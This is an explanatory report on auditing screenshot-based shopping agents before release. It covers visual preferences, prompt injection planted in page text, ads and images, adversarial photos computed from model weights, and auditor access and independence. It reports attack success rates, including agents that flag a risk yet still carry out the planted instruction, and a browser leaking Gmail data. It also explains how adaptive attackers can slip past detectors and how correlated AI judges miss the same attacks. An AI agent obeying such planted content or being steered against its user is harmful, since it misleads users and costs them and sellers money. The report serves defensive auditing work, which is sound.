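# Auditing image-based AI agents before release: what visual tests can check and what they miss

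## How image-based agents see a page, and what a visual audit is

An image-based agent is software that carries out tasks on a computer by looking at pictures of the screen. A person types a request, such as finding a steel kettle for under $40, and the agent opens a shop's website, compares the kettles and sometimes buys one. The decisions come from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, including commands to act. A second piece of software, the harness, prepares the model's input and carries out its commands. A visual audit is a structured test of how an agent's actions depend on what it sees, and is meant to help people decide whether to release the agent.

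Personal agents that shop and book for their users became a mass-market product in the autumn of 2026. Meta opened its agent, Muse, on September 8, and six weeks later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. He also said that a quarter of them use Muse daily and that shopping is the most common use (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Sales through agents are still tiny. Uber counted four rides and 500 food orders from agents in a week of about 320 million transactions (TechSpot, 2026, *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb reveal how few people are actually using AI*). The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in total payments over the same period a year earlier (Landymore,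 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*).

So far, agents seem to look at shops much more than they buy from them. In October, 85% of agents' requests went to product and search pages, according to figures from the security firm HUMAN reported in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). Agents compare items on these pages, so this is where an item's appearance could matter most. None of these counts separates agents that work from screenshots from agents that read a page's code, so the number of people who rely on screenshot-based agents is uncertain. That number may also shrink. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents eventually to stop navigating websites the way a person does and to deal with businesses' own agents instead.

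### One step of the loop

An agent works in a loop. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each turn of the loop into four stages.

1. The harness builds an observation from the current page. Han and colleagues write this as a pair, *O* = (*I*, *C*), where *I* is a screenshot and *C* is a list of the page elements on which the agent could act next, such as buttons, links and product listings. Each element on the list carries a label, often a number.
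2. The model receives the observation together with the user's request and answers in free text. In their example it recommends clicking element 21 because that element matches the product the user wants.
3. The harness searches the answer for a command in a fixed format. It keeps "Click [21]" and discards the explanation.
4. The harness looks up which element bears the number 21 and makes the browser click it. The page changes, and the loop starts again.

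The model does not act on the page directly, so what the browser does may differ from what the model chose. If the shop reorders its listings when the page reloads, number 21 may belong to a different product. If the answer does not fit the format that the harness expects, the browser may not click anything. Han and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only when the browser carries out the action that the attacker wanted. Likewise, an auditor who shows pictures to the model without the harness is not testing the product that customers will use.

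Commercial agents follow the same loop with additions. Google's *Computer use* describes a version in which the model's response may include a separate safety system's decision to allow the action, block it or require the user's approval first. Other developers no longer limit the model to one action per screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lets the model return several actions in one response, such as clicking a search box and then typing, and the harness runs them in order. Because one response can complete a multistep task, Anthropic tells developers who want a human to confirm important actions to put that check before each individual action. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write a short program, with loops and conditions if needed, which the harness then runs. With either method, one misleading screenshot can lead to a series of actions. Auditors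 therefore need the harness's record of every action, since the screenshots may not show the ones in between.

### The same page, received two ways

An example shop page has a search box at the top and two steel kettles listed below it. One holds 1.7 litres and costs $34; the other holds 1.5 litres and costs $38. Each has a photo and an "Add to cart" button.

A computer-use agent receives only a screenshot of this page. The model has to find the right button in the picture and give its position. Google's models give positions on a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen, and the harness converts them to pixels. Suppose the model clicks at (450, 600) in a window 1440 pixels wide and 900 high. The harness computes 450/1000 × 1440 = 648 and 600/1000 × 900 = 540, so the browser clicks 648 pixels from the left and 540 from the top.

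A browser-use agent receives a screenshot together with a list of page elements from the page's code. In the format of Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the list for the kettle page would look roughly like this:

```
textbox "Search products" [ref_1]
link "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres, $34" [ref_2]
button "Add to cart" [ref_3]
link "Steel kettle, 1.5 litres, $38" [ref_4]
button "Add to cart" [ref_5]
```

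The model can now output a click on ref_3, and the harness finds the matching button. If a banner loads late and pushes everything down, ref_3 still refers to the button for the cheaper kettle, while the point (648, 540) may now be on something else.

The list only partly protects a browser-use agent from visual problems. It contains almost nothing about the photos, so any effect of lighting or background on the model's choice comes through the screenshot, for both agents. Han and colleagues make a related point about visually rich pages, where the model relies on the screenshot to tell the listed elements apart. Some parts of a page have no useful entry on the list, including graphics that the page draws as it runs and many frames that load from another site. For those parts, according to Anthropic, the browser-use agent falls back on screenshots and positions.

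The list also contains material that a person looking at the page would miss. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on Salesforce's business software, includes a real list whose first two entries are "Skip to Navigation" and "Skip to Main Content", links that websites usually hide from people who do not use a screen reader. Anthropic's tool can, on request, return elements outside the visible part of the window. Anthropic also advises reading the list before taking a screenshot, since the list often takes less processing. A browser-use agent may therefore complete some steps without a picture, and an auditor can identify those steps only from the harness's logs.

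Agents that rely only on screenshots are clumsy but remain common, because every program with a display can supply a screenshot. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks across several platforms, uses screenshots alone in its main experiments for that reason. The alternative is the accessibility tree, the structured description of a page or program that screen readers use, but it can be incomplete or missing. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) sorts web agents by what they mainly read, and lists the computer-use agents of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among those that use screenshots. Other agents work mainly from page code or the accessibility tree. A visual audit has less to find in those, though they can still fall for misleading text.

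### Three families of visual failure

An agent has a visual vulnerability if a change to what it sees can shift its action against the user's interest. Auditors look for these vulnerabilities with three families of tests.

- **Appearance that shifts choices.** An agent may buy the smaller, dearer kettle because its photo shows a sunlit kitchen, and a systematic tendency of this sort, with the item itself unchanged, is a visual preference.
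- **Messages and page design that divert the agent.** Somebody may display text on the page that gets the agent to do what its author wants in place of the user's task (visual prompt injection), or the shop itself may steer visitors into an extra warranty that they would not otherwise take (manipulative design, also known as dark patterns).
- **Altered images that mislead the model.** An attacker may alter the kettle's photo by computation so that the model misreads it, often with no change that a person would notice, which makes the photo an adversarial image.

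The three families differ in how much intent and skill they require. Someone can post a better-lit photo with no bad intent and no knowledge of AI. Planting a message takes intent but little skill, and Anthropic warns that instructions on webpages or inside images might override the user's own. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tests this danger on both computer-use and browser-use agents. Altering an image by computation takes the most technical skill. Han and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an openly available model and to the harness's code while they prepare the picture, but control nothing else on the page once the picture is there.

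### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of a proactive visual audit comes from research on visual preferences. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) begins with choices that people now hand over to agents and that depend partly on looks: which product to buy, which applicant to shortlist, which house or hotel to consider. People tacitly assume that the agent will choose as they would have, or at least in their interest. That assumption may be false, and even where it holds on average, Cherep and colleagues argue that superficial but plausible changes in presentation could steer both people and agents. In automated settings, these shifts can spread quickly across platforms.

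Cherep and colleagues want methods that reveal such sensitivities before anyone exploits them at scale, because somebody may eventually find them if they exist. Attackers would search for them on purpose, and competition could lead sellers to exploit them unintentionally. For example, a seller might try several photos of a kettle and keep whichever sells best. Once enough of the buyers are agents, the seller will end up with photos that suit agents, even without knowing anything about vision-language models. Cherep and colleagues offer their own method, which repeatedly edits photos and records which edits get chosen more often, as support for "more proactive auditing and governance of image-based AI agents".

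The experiments in *Visual Persuasion* shifted the choices of current models, so a deliberate search does find weaknesses. The paper does not measure whether ordinary competition among sellers is already finding the same ones. Agents placed so few orders in November 2026 that sellers have little reason yet to cater to them. That could change fast, given that one product gained 10 million sign-ups in six weeks. A developer deciding on release therefore has to consider next year's sellers as well as this year's. Cherep and colleagues also acknowledge that the procedure that finds a weakness produces the images that exploit it.

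The paper discusses how to organise an audit only in general terms. Cherep and colleagues hope that measuring visual sensitivities will support targeted red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), checks under varying conditions, and clearer boundaries for when not to use such an agent. They do not specify who should run the test, what counts as a pass, or whether the law should require it. No standard procedure for visual audits seems to exist elsewhere either. Researchers have working methods for all three families of test, but only proposals for how to use the results to decide whether to release an agent.

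### How an audit differs from a benchmark

Most published scores for agents come from capability benchmarks, which measure whether the agent did the task. An audit tests what besides the task could change the agent's actions. Cherep and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between functional evaluation, which measures competence, and behavioural evaluation, which studies what a model does and which inputs drive it.

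The user wants a steel kettle for under $40, and the two kettles both qualify. The agent puts the $34 kettle in the cart, and a benchmark that checks the cart against the request records a success. A tester then changes only the background of the $38 kettle's photo and runs the task again. This time the agent picks the $38 kettle, and the benchmark records another success. An auditor would report the switch as a finding, provided that it recurs over enough runs to rule out chance. An agent could therefore get full marks on the benchmark even if the photo background determines which qualifying product it buys.

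A test's name doesn't reliably show whether it is a benchmark or an audit. *VPI-Bench* is a benchmark by title, but its 306 test cases measure how often instructions on a page divert the agent, which is an audit question. *ComponentBench* (2026) comes close to an audit in design, since it runs the same task with a bare screenshot, with numbered marks drawn over the screenshot, and with an added text description of the page, but its purpose is to find the page components on which agents fail. Its comparison of computer-use agents with browser-use agents can also mislead, because its fourth setup, a separate browser-use framework, can take up to four actions per turn. That allows 80 actions within a budget of 20 steps, while the other three setups get 20. If the browser-use agent does better, the extra actions may explain part of the difference, along with its access to a list of page elements.

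An auditor still needs the benchmark scores, because an incompetent agent can look safe. For example, an agent that rarely manages to add anything to a cart will rarely add the wrong item, whatever is on the page.

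## Setting the scope and the auditor's access

Before testing begins, the auditor and the developer have to agree on what they are testing, which adversaries they assume and which outcomes count as harm. These choices determine what the auditor can conclude afterwards and how much access the audit requires, so it makes sense to write the scope before negotiating access. In practice, access may be settled first. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. An auditor in that position has to restrict the scope to what can be tested that way.

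### The model, the harness or the product

Auditing the model alone takes the least work. The auditor shows it a screenshot, asks what to click and reads the answer. A wider audit covers the model in its harness, and the widest covers the full product, including the safeguards and spending limits that customers will get. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents over several turns of conversation, treats safety as a property of a model in a particular harness and environment.

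Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, measured how much the harness matters. They wrote 128 test cases, each of which pairs a harmless request with a hostile instruction in something the agent reads along the way, such as a web page, a message or a set-up guide. They ran four models in the same three harnesses, three times per case. These are the attack success rates, meaning the share of runs in which the attacker's goal came about:

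| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 fails more than half the time in OpenClaw and about one time in eight in Nanobot. The ranking also changes, with MiniMax M3 doing best in two of the harnesses and GLM-5.2 in the third. The cases do not test screenshots, and another model judged the outcomes, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to image-based agents. The likely cause still applies to those agents, because the harness determines which tools, permissions and stored information the model works with, whether it processes text or images.

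Published safety results rarely cover agents themselves. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four. Nearly all 30 relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Someone who looks up the safety of a shopping agent may therefore find results for its underlying model but none for the agent.

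The full product is the natural thing to audit before a release decision, because that is what the developer will release. It is also the hardest to specify, partly because its settings can change. In all three harnesses that Bai and colleagues tested, attacks were most successful during set-up, when untrusted guidance could get the agent to weaken its own security settings. The auditor should therefore record the settings and who can change them. The product may also change during the audit. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much in the four weeks before release that evaluators have tested something too different from what customers receive.

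One partial remedy is to check a cryptographic hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) suggest this in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, a paper on outside assessment of general-purpose AI. For an agent, the auditor would also want hashes of the harness code and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

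### The assumed adversary

Adversaries differ in what they control on the page and what they know about the agent, so a scope statement has to specify both.

An ordinary seller controls little of a shopping site. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for tools that detect planted instructions, distinguishes a site's owner from its users, who include sellers uploading listings with images and descriptions. A visual audit can limit the seller to a single product photo. The seller cannot choose where the photo appears or which products surround it. In the attack that Han and colleagues study, the attacker may know the shop's general layout and what its customers usually want, but not the exact request.

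An advertiser controls one ad slot on a page. *AdInject* (2025) allows the advertiser text, images and links but no code, so the ad cannot do anything on the page where it appears. But clicking the ad opens another page, which the advertiser may own. If the scope includes advertisers, the auditor should click the ad and test the page it opens.

The owner of a page can change its text, styling and layout and make pop-ups appear. *SecureWebArena* (2025), a benchmark built on working copies of shops, forums and other sites, assumes that a malicious owner cannot change the browser's own address bar and settings or the agent's system prompt. *WAInjectBench* treats a hacker who has taken over a site as equivalent to its owner.

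Real web pages mix content from different people. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), a defence for web agents, sorts page content by whether it comes from the site's developer, its users, marketplace sellers or outside parties such as advertisers. An auditor could use these categories to mark which regions of a typical shop page each adversary could fill. A scope limited to sellers and advertisers, for example, would leave out users, who supply the reviews and customer photos.

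Assuming that an attacker has too much power makes the results hard to interpret. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) restricts its attackers to reviews, ratings and the product information that sellers supply, because no real seller or reviewer can rewrite the whole page. Assuming too little power is just as misleading, because an agent that withstands a hostile photo may still obey a hostile pop-up. Auditors should therefore report a separate result for each adversary, since an average over all of them wouldn't describe any particular one.

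Attackers also differ in what they know, regardless of how much they control. The advertiser in *AdInject* knows nothing about the agent and cannot test the ad on it. Han and colleagues' attacker starts with the model and the harness code. Villa and Tan allow for attackers who work out the user's task through web tracking. How much knowledge the auditor should assume depends largely on the model. If anyone can download it, the auditor should assume that a motivated seller has done so.

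An agent's visual preferences can affect its choices even when no one is attacking it. If the scope statement covers only attacks, the audit will exclude any effect of an innocent photo on those choices.

### The harm that counts

An attack on a web agent can harm people other than its user. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark covering 12 kinds of harm to users, sellers and the platform that hosts the shop. They ran 3,168 attacks on two web agents, each with two models from 2025. Instructions planted in page content succeeded at rates between 42% and 69%. Attacks aimed at sellers worked most often. Those aimed at users worked in roughly half of the runs and mostly left the requested task intact, so a user who checked only whether the right product had arrived would usually have noticed nothing.

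Wang and colleagues also describe a planted review that steers the agent towards one product. The user may be happy with the purchase, but competing sellers lose a sale and the platform's rankings become less valuable. Whether this is a harm depends on whose interests the audit protects, so a consumer group and a marketplace could reasonably disagree.

There is a similar dispute about small shifts in choice. *Prismata* gives an agent only the permissions its task requires, and Villa and Tan acknowledge that a fake review can still sway which product the agent buys. They leave that problem to the platform's moderators and the model's own reasoning. This is sensible for a permission system, since the user did permit the agent to buy a kettle. But an audit that counted only permission breaches as harm could never produce a finding from the first family of visual tests, where appearance shifts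 the choice. The loss may be $4 on one order, but it recurs for every user whose agent sees the same photo.

### A running example

Cartwright is an invented shopping agent that will serve as an example from here on. This browser-use agent runs on a vision-language model that anyone can download, inside a harness that its developer keeps private. It must ask the user to confirm before spending more than $200 on a task. A detector checks each screenshot for planted instructions.

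Published audit methods give some idea of what its scope statement should contain. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026), for example, lists the risks it covers, what the adversary can do, which components it takes to be sound and what it leaves out. Along those lines, Cartwright's could read:

The audit covers version 1.0 of Cartwright as customers will receive it, with its default settings, safeguards and limit of $200 per task. It assumes three adversaries, each acting alone: a seller who controls one product photo, an advertiser who controls one ad slot, and a shop owner who controls a whole page. All three can download the model, but none can change the harness, the browser or the user's request. Harm means Cartwright spends money or discloses personal data in a way the user did not ask for, or buys a different product when only the presentation has changed, whether or not anyone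 intended this. The audit leaves out attacks through email or files, stolen accounts, and losses to competing sellers.

Small changes in wording would change what the audit covers. If the limit were $200 per order, a page that got Cartwright to order three times could cost the user $600. Leaving out competing sellers is convenient for the developer, but a marketplace that commissioned the audit should object, given how often attacks on sellers succeeded in Wang and colleagues' tests. Under the definition of harm, a switch from the $34 kettle to the $38 one counts as a finding if only a photo's background changed. The spending limit wouldn't prevent that switch, since both kettles cost far less than $200.

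### From scope to access

Once the scope is written, the auditor can decide what access to request. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), guidance from a US telecommunications agency, says that the degree of access should depend on the question. Access to inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully, but commenters told the agency that judging the damage from malicious use may require much more. One commenter argued that auditors should be able to simulate an attacker who has stolen the model. By the same reasoning, the auditor in a visual audit should know at least as much as the scope allows the adversary to know. For Cartwright, that includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

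The table is a proposal that matches tests for Cartwright to the least access that each requires.

| Test | Least access | What is lost with less |
|---|---|---|
| Does a product's photo change which product Cartwright buys? | Black-box access | Customers receive the product before any outsider has tested it |
| Does a page get an unwanted item or warranty into the order? | Black-box access | As above |
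| Does Cartwright take a harmful step on the way to a correct purchase? | Black-box access with action logs | The order is correct, so the run may count as a pass |
| Does the model itself resist a planted instruction, or does the detector stop it? | The same, with safeguards switched off | A weak model behind a good detector looks like a strong model |
| Can someone with the weights compute a photo that takes over the purchase? | White-box access | Only trial and error, or images made for other models, remain; if they fail, a better attack may still exist |

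The names of these levels are not settled. Charnock and colleagues count the model's raw written reasoning as black-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as grey-box, the level between black and white. For a safety filter, Charnock and colleagues count switching it off as black-box access, seeing its verdicts as grey-box, and inspecting it directly as white-box. A contract that promises "black-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute, so it is safer to list the items the auditor can access.

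**Black-box access.** The auditor builds test pages, gives Cartwright a task and looks at the order. This is enough to study visual preferences, because the order shows which product Cartwright bought. The main obstacle is that these tests need many repeated runs. Charnock and colleagues point out that the rate limits on a commercial product may prevent statistically significant results, so an auditor should ask for higher limits. Outsiders can also test a released product without the developer's help, but NTIA notes that they risk legal claims, for instance over terms of service.

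**Action logs.** Suppose Cartwright buys the right kettle but first types the user's home address into a form on another site. The order would look correct, and only a record of every action would show the leak. Cartwright's closing message to the user can't replace that record. When Bai and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw, it identified a concrete risk in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7%. Because these figures add up to 146.9%, the agent must have both identified a risk and let the attack through in at least 46.9% of runs.

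One weakness of logs is that the developer usually produces them. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that even privileged access cannot establish what happened if the audited company could have altered the records. They also want each important record to state what it covers, because an authentic record may be incomplete. In a register of web addresses they cite, 74 readings stopped at exactly the recording tool's size limit, so each was a genuine record of only the first part of a response. A log for Cartwright could be incomplete in the same way if it kept the clicks but dropped the text the agent typed. An auditor who runs the test shop can partly check the developer's logs against the shop server's own record of orders and submitted forms.

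Testing with safeguards switched off shows how much of an agent's resistance comes from the model itself. In an invented example, an instruction planted in a page succeeds in 2 of 100 runs with the detector on. With the detector off, it might succeed in 3 runs or in 60. If it succeeds in 3, most of the resistance comes from the model. If it succeeds in 60, most of it comes from the detector, and an adaptive attacker could undo that protection by revising the page until the detector misses the instruction. The auditor has to report both results, because no customer will use the product with the detector off.

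**White-box access.** To compute an adversarial image, an attacker needs to know how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, which can be calculated directly from the weights. The auditor also needs the harness code, which turns that answer into a click. The section on altered images covers what such attacks achieve. White-box access is unavailable for many agents because their developers rent the model from another company and don't have the weights to share.

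An auditor's access also includes time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that failed. A visual audit needs test pages made for the agent being audited, and building them would probably take up the week.

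### An audit that starts from the code

Some methods assume that the auditor works for the developer. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a security audit for agents before release in which the auditor is a trusted party, typically a maintainer of the software or an in-house engineer. The auditor has the source code, prompts, tool definitions, permission settings and safeguards, and can also run the agent and read its logs.

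The method first maps the agent's components and the connections between them, marking known weaknesses and safeguards. It then looks for routes through this map from something an outsider controls, such as an uploaded file, to a dangerous operation, such as running a system command. Finally, it writes a test for each route, places it inside a realistic task and runs the agent to see whether the harm occurs. On five open-source coding agents, it found 70 routes and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking an average of 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the reported issues now have entries in the public catalogue of software flaws.

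*AGENTLENS* mostly targets flaws in the software around the model and is not a visual audit, but it helps show what access an auditor needs. On Langflow, an agent-building tool, it confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, while a rival method that only analyses code confirmed none, so reading the code was not enough. *AGENTLENS* also never examines the model's weights. A developer can therefore grant white-box access to the harness code and prompts without the weights, and that alone could help an auditor considerably.

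An outsider with the same access could take the place of the assumed in-house auditor. Lv and colleagues were outsiders to the agents they audited, but they had this access because the code was public. With a private harness like Cartwright's, an outside auditor would need the developer's agreement. The next section considers whether an employee's findings deserve the same trust as an outsider's.

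### The case against wide access, and the replies

Developers have reasons to refuse auditors access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, details these reasons and rates how much each kind of access would help someone steal, copy or sabotage a model. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

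- **Theft of the model.** Reading the weights rates high, because a person who can read them may be able to copy them. Even ordinary questions and answers rate medium, since a rival can train a copy on the answers.
- **Trade secrets.** Knowledge of training data and methods rates high for helping a competitor build something similar. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.
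- **Leaked vulnerabilities.** Evaluation results rate high for accidental exposure. They amount to a list of what works against the product.

The ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their real cases give only modest support to the fear that auditors will leak secrets. In one, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In the other cases they describe, the loss began with an employee, a contractor, customers or hackers. Companies disclose few such incidents, though, so a short list of known leaks is weak evidence that leaks are rare.

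Developers can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the weights to themselves. Meta had handed out copies, which an audit does not require. Tlaie and Farrell prefer evaluations on the developer's premises, where the developer keeps full control over access. They also call such evaluations "currently unfeasible", mainly because no international body oversees AI and governments may regard foreign inspectors as intruders. That objection applies to compulsory inspections across borders, but has little force when a developer invites an auditor to examine a shopping agent. Tlaie and Farrell recommend voluntary visits in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues point to other industries that already use document rooms, escorts and background checks.

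The auditor can also test the model remotely while its weights stay on the developer's servers, which Tlaie and Farrell call de facto white-box access. To make adversarial images, the auditor could submit a photo and get back the direction in which to change each pixel. Charnock and colleagues warn that enough of these answers could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read, may offer stronger protection. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered these the most promising technical option but did not know whether the environments could handle models with billions of parameters. Hurel and colleagues recommended them as a control in 2026.

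The developer can also grant access in stages. Hurel and colleagues propose tying access to the task, with accounts that expire automatically. In a visual audit, the developer could follow the order of the table above and give access to the weights last, only for the tests on altered images. If the black-box tests reveal failures serious enough to stop the release, the developer can fix them before the auditor needs the weights.

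For the people involved, the RUSI paper recommends security screening and contracts covering confidentiality and data deletion. Tlaie and Farrell add training in handling sensitive material, and insist that none of these measures should weaken protection for whistleblowers. All of them take up the developer's staff time, which may be harder for a small company to spare.

The risk that vulnerabilities leak is the hardest to contain, because an audit has to find them to be useful. If a photo makes Cartwright buy a particular kettle, the same technique would work for any seller who learned it. Hurel and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to disclose findings and how to store and delete test records. This reduces the risk, but the developer's engineers still need the photo to fix the problem.

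The argument from theft mostly does not apply to Cartwright, because its model is open to anyone, unlike the closed models that Hurel and colleagues studied. The auditor can run the weights on their own machines. They would need the developer only for the harness code, the system prompt and the detector's settings, which the auditor could examine in a secure room. The test images would then need more protection than the model.

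## Choosing the auditor and checking what the law requires

Cartwright's developer could give the audit to its own staff, a government institute, independent researchers, a business that plans to deploy the agent, or a paid outside firm. Even if all five ran the same test pages and got the same numbers, readers would have reason to trust some reports more than others, because some auditors lose money or work if the agent fails. As of December 2026, the choice is almost entirely the developer's, since hardly any law requires anyone to test how a shopping agent acts on what it sees.

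### Five possible auditors

The fee in this table comes from a rough estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* for a basic audit of a leading AI system. The other entries are judgements.

| Auditor | Knowledge | Independence | Usual access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Knows the harness best | Lowest | Everything the developer holds | Staff time |
| Government institute | Has attacked several developers' models | High | What the developer volunteers | Public money |
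| Independent researchers | Deep on one kind of failure | High | Released products and open models | Grants and fees for running models |
| Business deploying the agent | Knows its own pages and customers | Mixed | The product as delivered | Staff time and test orders |
| Paid outside firm | Has attacked many products, but is new to this one | Depends on the contract | What the contract grants | Roughly $300,000 to $600,000 |

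The developer's own team can start testing months before anyone else and fix faults the day it finds them. Anthropic tested its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, this way before a limited release in August 2025. Across 123 test cases, planted instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time before the company added new safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. An in-house team can evidently publish unflattering results, but the company also decided what to test and when to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow tests or approve products early to meet launch dates, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting manufacturers certify their own work.

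Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They chose the inputs themselves, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, so the figure illustrates their model and is not a measurement of real audits. One advantage of in-house testing is that outsiders can check it with fairly little effort by repeating a random sample of the tests.

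Government institutes have no client to please. In January 2025, the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of attempts, while the strongest new attack written for the tests succeeded in 81%. The agent read text such as emails, not screenshots, but an auditor of image-based agents who runs only well-known attacks could underestimate the danger just as badly.

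A shopping agent is unlikely to be a priority for such an institute, however. Governments also struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private auditors do most of the work. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. Even so, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have tested some systems directly and found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed.

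Independent researchers have produced much of the public evidence on visual failures. Wang and colleagues, for example, attacked web agents that already existed. The main objection to relying on researchers is that they usually get a product when customers do, and they study what interests them. A developer could address this by inviting them in before release, under a contract that protects their right to publish. Researchers could start even earlier with Cartwright, because its model is open to anyone.

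A supermarket chain that offers Cartwright to its customers can test it on its own pages, with the photos the agent will see. But the chain's interests may differ from the shopper's. It earns more when the agent picks the more expensive kettle, so it has little reason to look for that fault, although it also has to deal with the refunds and complaints. Deployers seem to publish few of their tests. *SCUBA* comes fairly close to one, since Salesforce's researchers ran agents on the company's own software, but it is a capability benchmark. A deployer's test is also not enough on its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* holds that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too.

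Some developers already pay outside firms to test their agents before release. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine its AI browser, Comet, before launch. The testers used planted instructions to get the browser's assistant to leak private data from a user's Gmail account. An outside firm can bring methods that the developer's staff have never tried, but it has a conflict of interest because the company it is judging is also its client.

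### When the audited company pays

An audit firm that fails Cartwright may not get the next contract, and a developer that expects a harsh verdict can look for a milder auditor. Financial auditing has long had this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, and notes that conflicts of interest persisted after reform.

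Product testing is a more encouraging precedent. The example of Underwriters Laboratories, a US safety-testing organisation, shows that manufacturers will choose to pay for certification if buyers avoid products without it. Such a certifier's reputation is probably worth more to it than any single client. Shopping agents have no equivalent label yet, so an auditor of Cartwright would have less to lose by being lenient.

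*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes remedies such as disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts that make it harder to shop around for a friendly auditor, and imposing waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. For its more demanding audits, someone other than the audited company has to pay.

European law offers a compromise in which the developer pays the auditor but does not choose it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, sets out this procedure for certain high-risk systems that need outside assessment before sale. The Commission assigns the work to an officially designated assessor, called a notified body, which acts on its behalf and is paid directly by the developer. Under the Act's ordinary procedure, the developer may usually choose the notified body. Neither procedure applies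 to Cartwright, but a marketplace could copy the Commission's by choosing the auditor for every agent whose developer wants it to trade there and billing the developer.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade this kind of independence from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, and a separate organisation paid by the audited company gets 2. A 3 requires that someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor, and that the auditor has enforceable rights of access. Most outside audits of algorithms score 2. Government institutes and independent researchers meet the payment condition but usually depend on the developer's goodwill for access, so they don't clearly earn a 3 either.

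Their scheme also grades, on the same scale, how few technical components the auditor shares with the agent and how hard it would be to falsify the evidence. The lowest of the three grades is the grade for the whole audit. A government institute could therefore have no commercial ties and still get a 1 overall if its findings rested on logs that the developer could edit.

### Auditors with the same blind spots

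A visual audit may take thousands of runs, so auditors are tempted to let another AI model judge the outcomes, as Bai and colleagues did. If the judge belongs to the same model family as the agent, both may misread the same picture. Suppose that the agent overlooks a planted instruction with probability *p*, that the judge overlooks it with the same probability, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In the model of Ghanem and Al-Bander, the probability that both miss it is

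*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.2 and unrelated misses, 4% of planted instructions get past both. With ρ = 0.5, the share triples to 12% (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12).

Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. If every pair of judges has correlation ρ, then *n* judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If we assume ρ = 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones, and any number of judges is equivalent to fewer than two. An auditor would have to measure the correlation for the particular agent and judge, for instance by having people check a sample of the runs.

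Much of a visual audit doesn't need an AI judge. A simple program can check the shop's order record to see which kettle Cartwright bought. The auditor needs a judge mainly for vaguer outcomes, such as whether the agent misled the user about a purchase. For those, a judge from another model family or a human reviewer would be safer.

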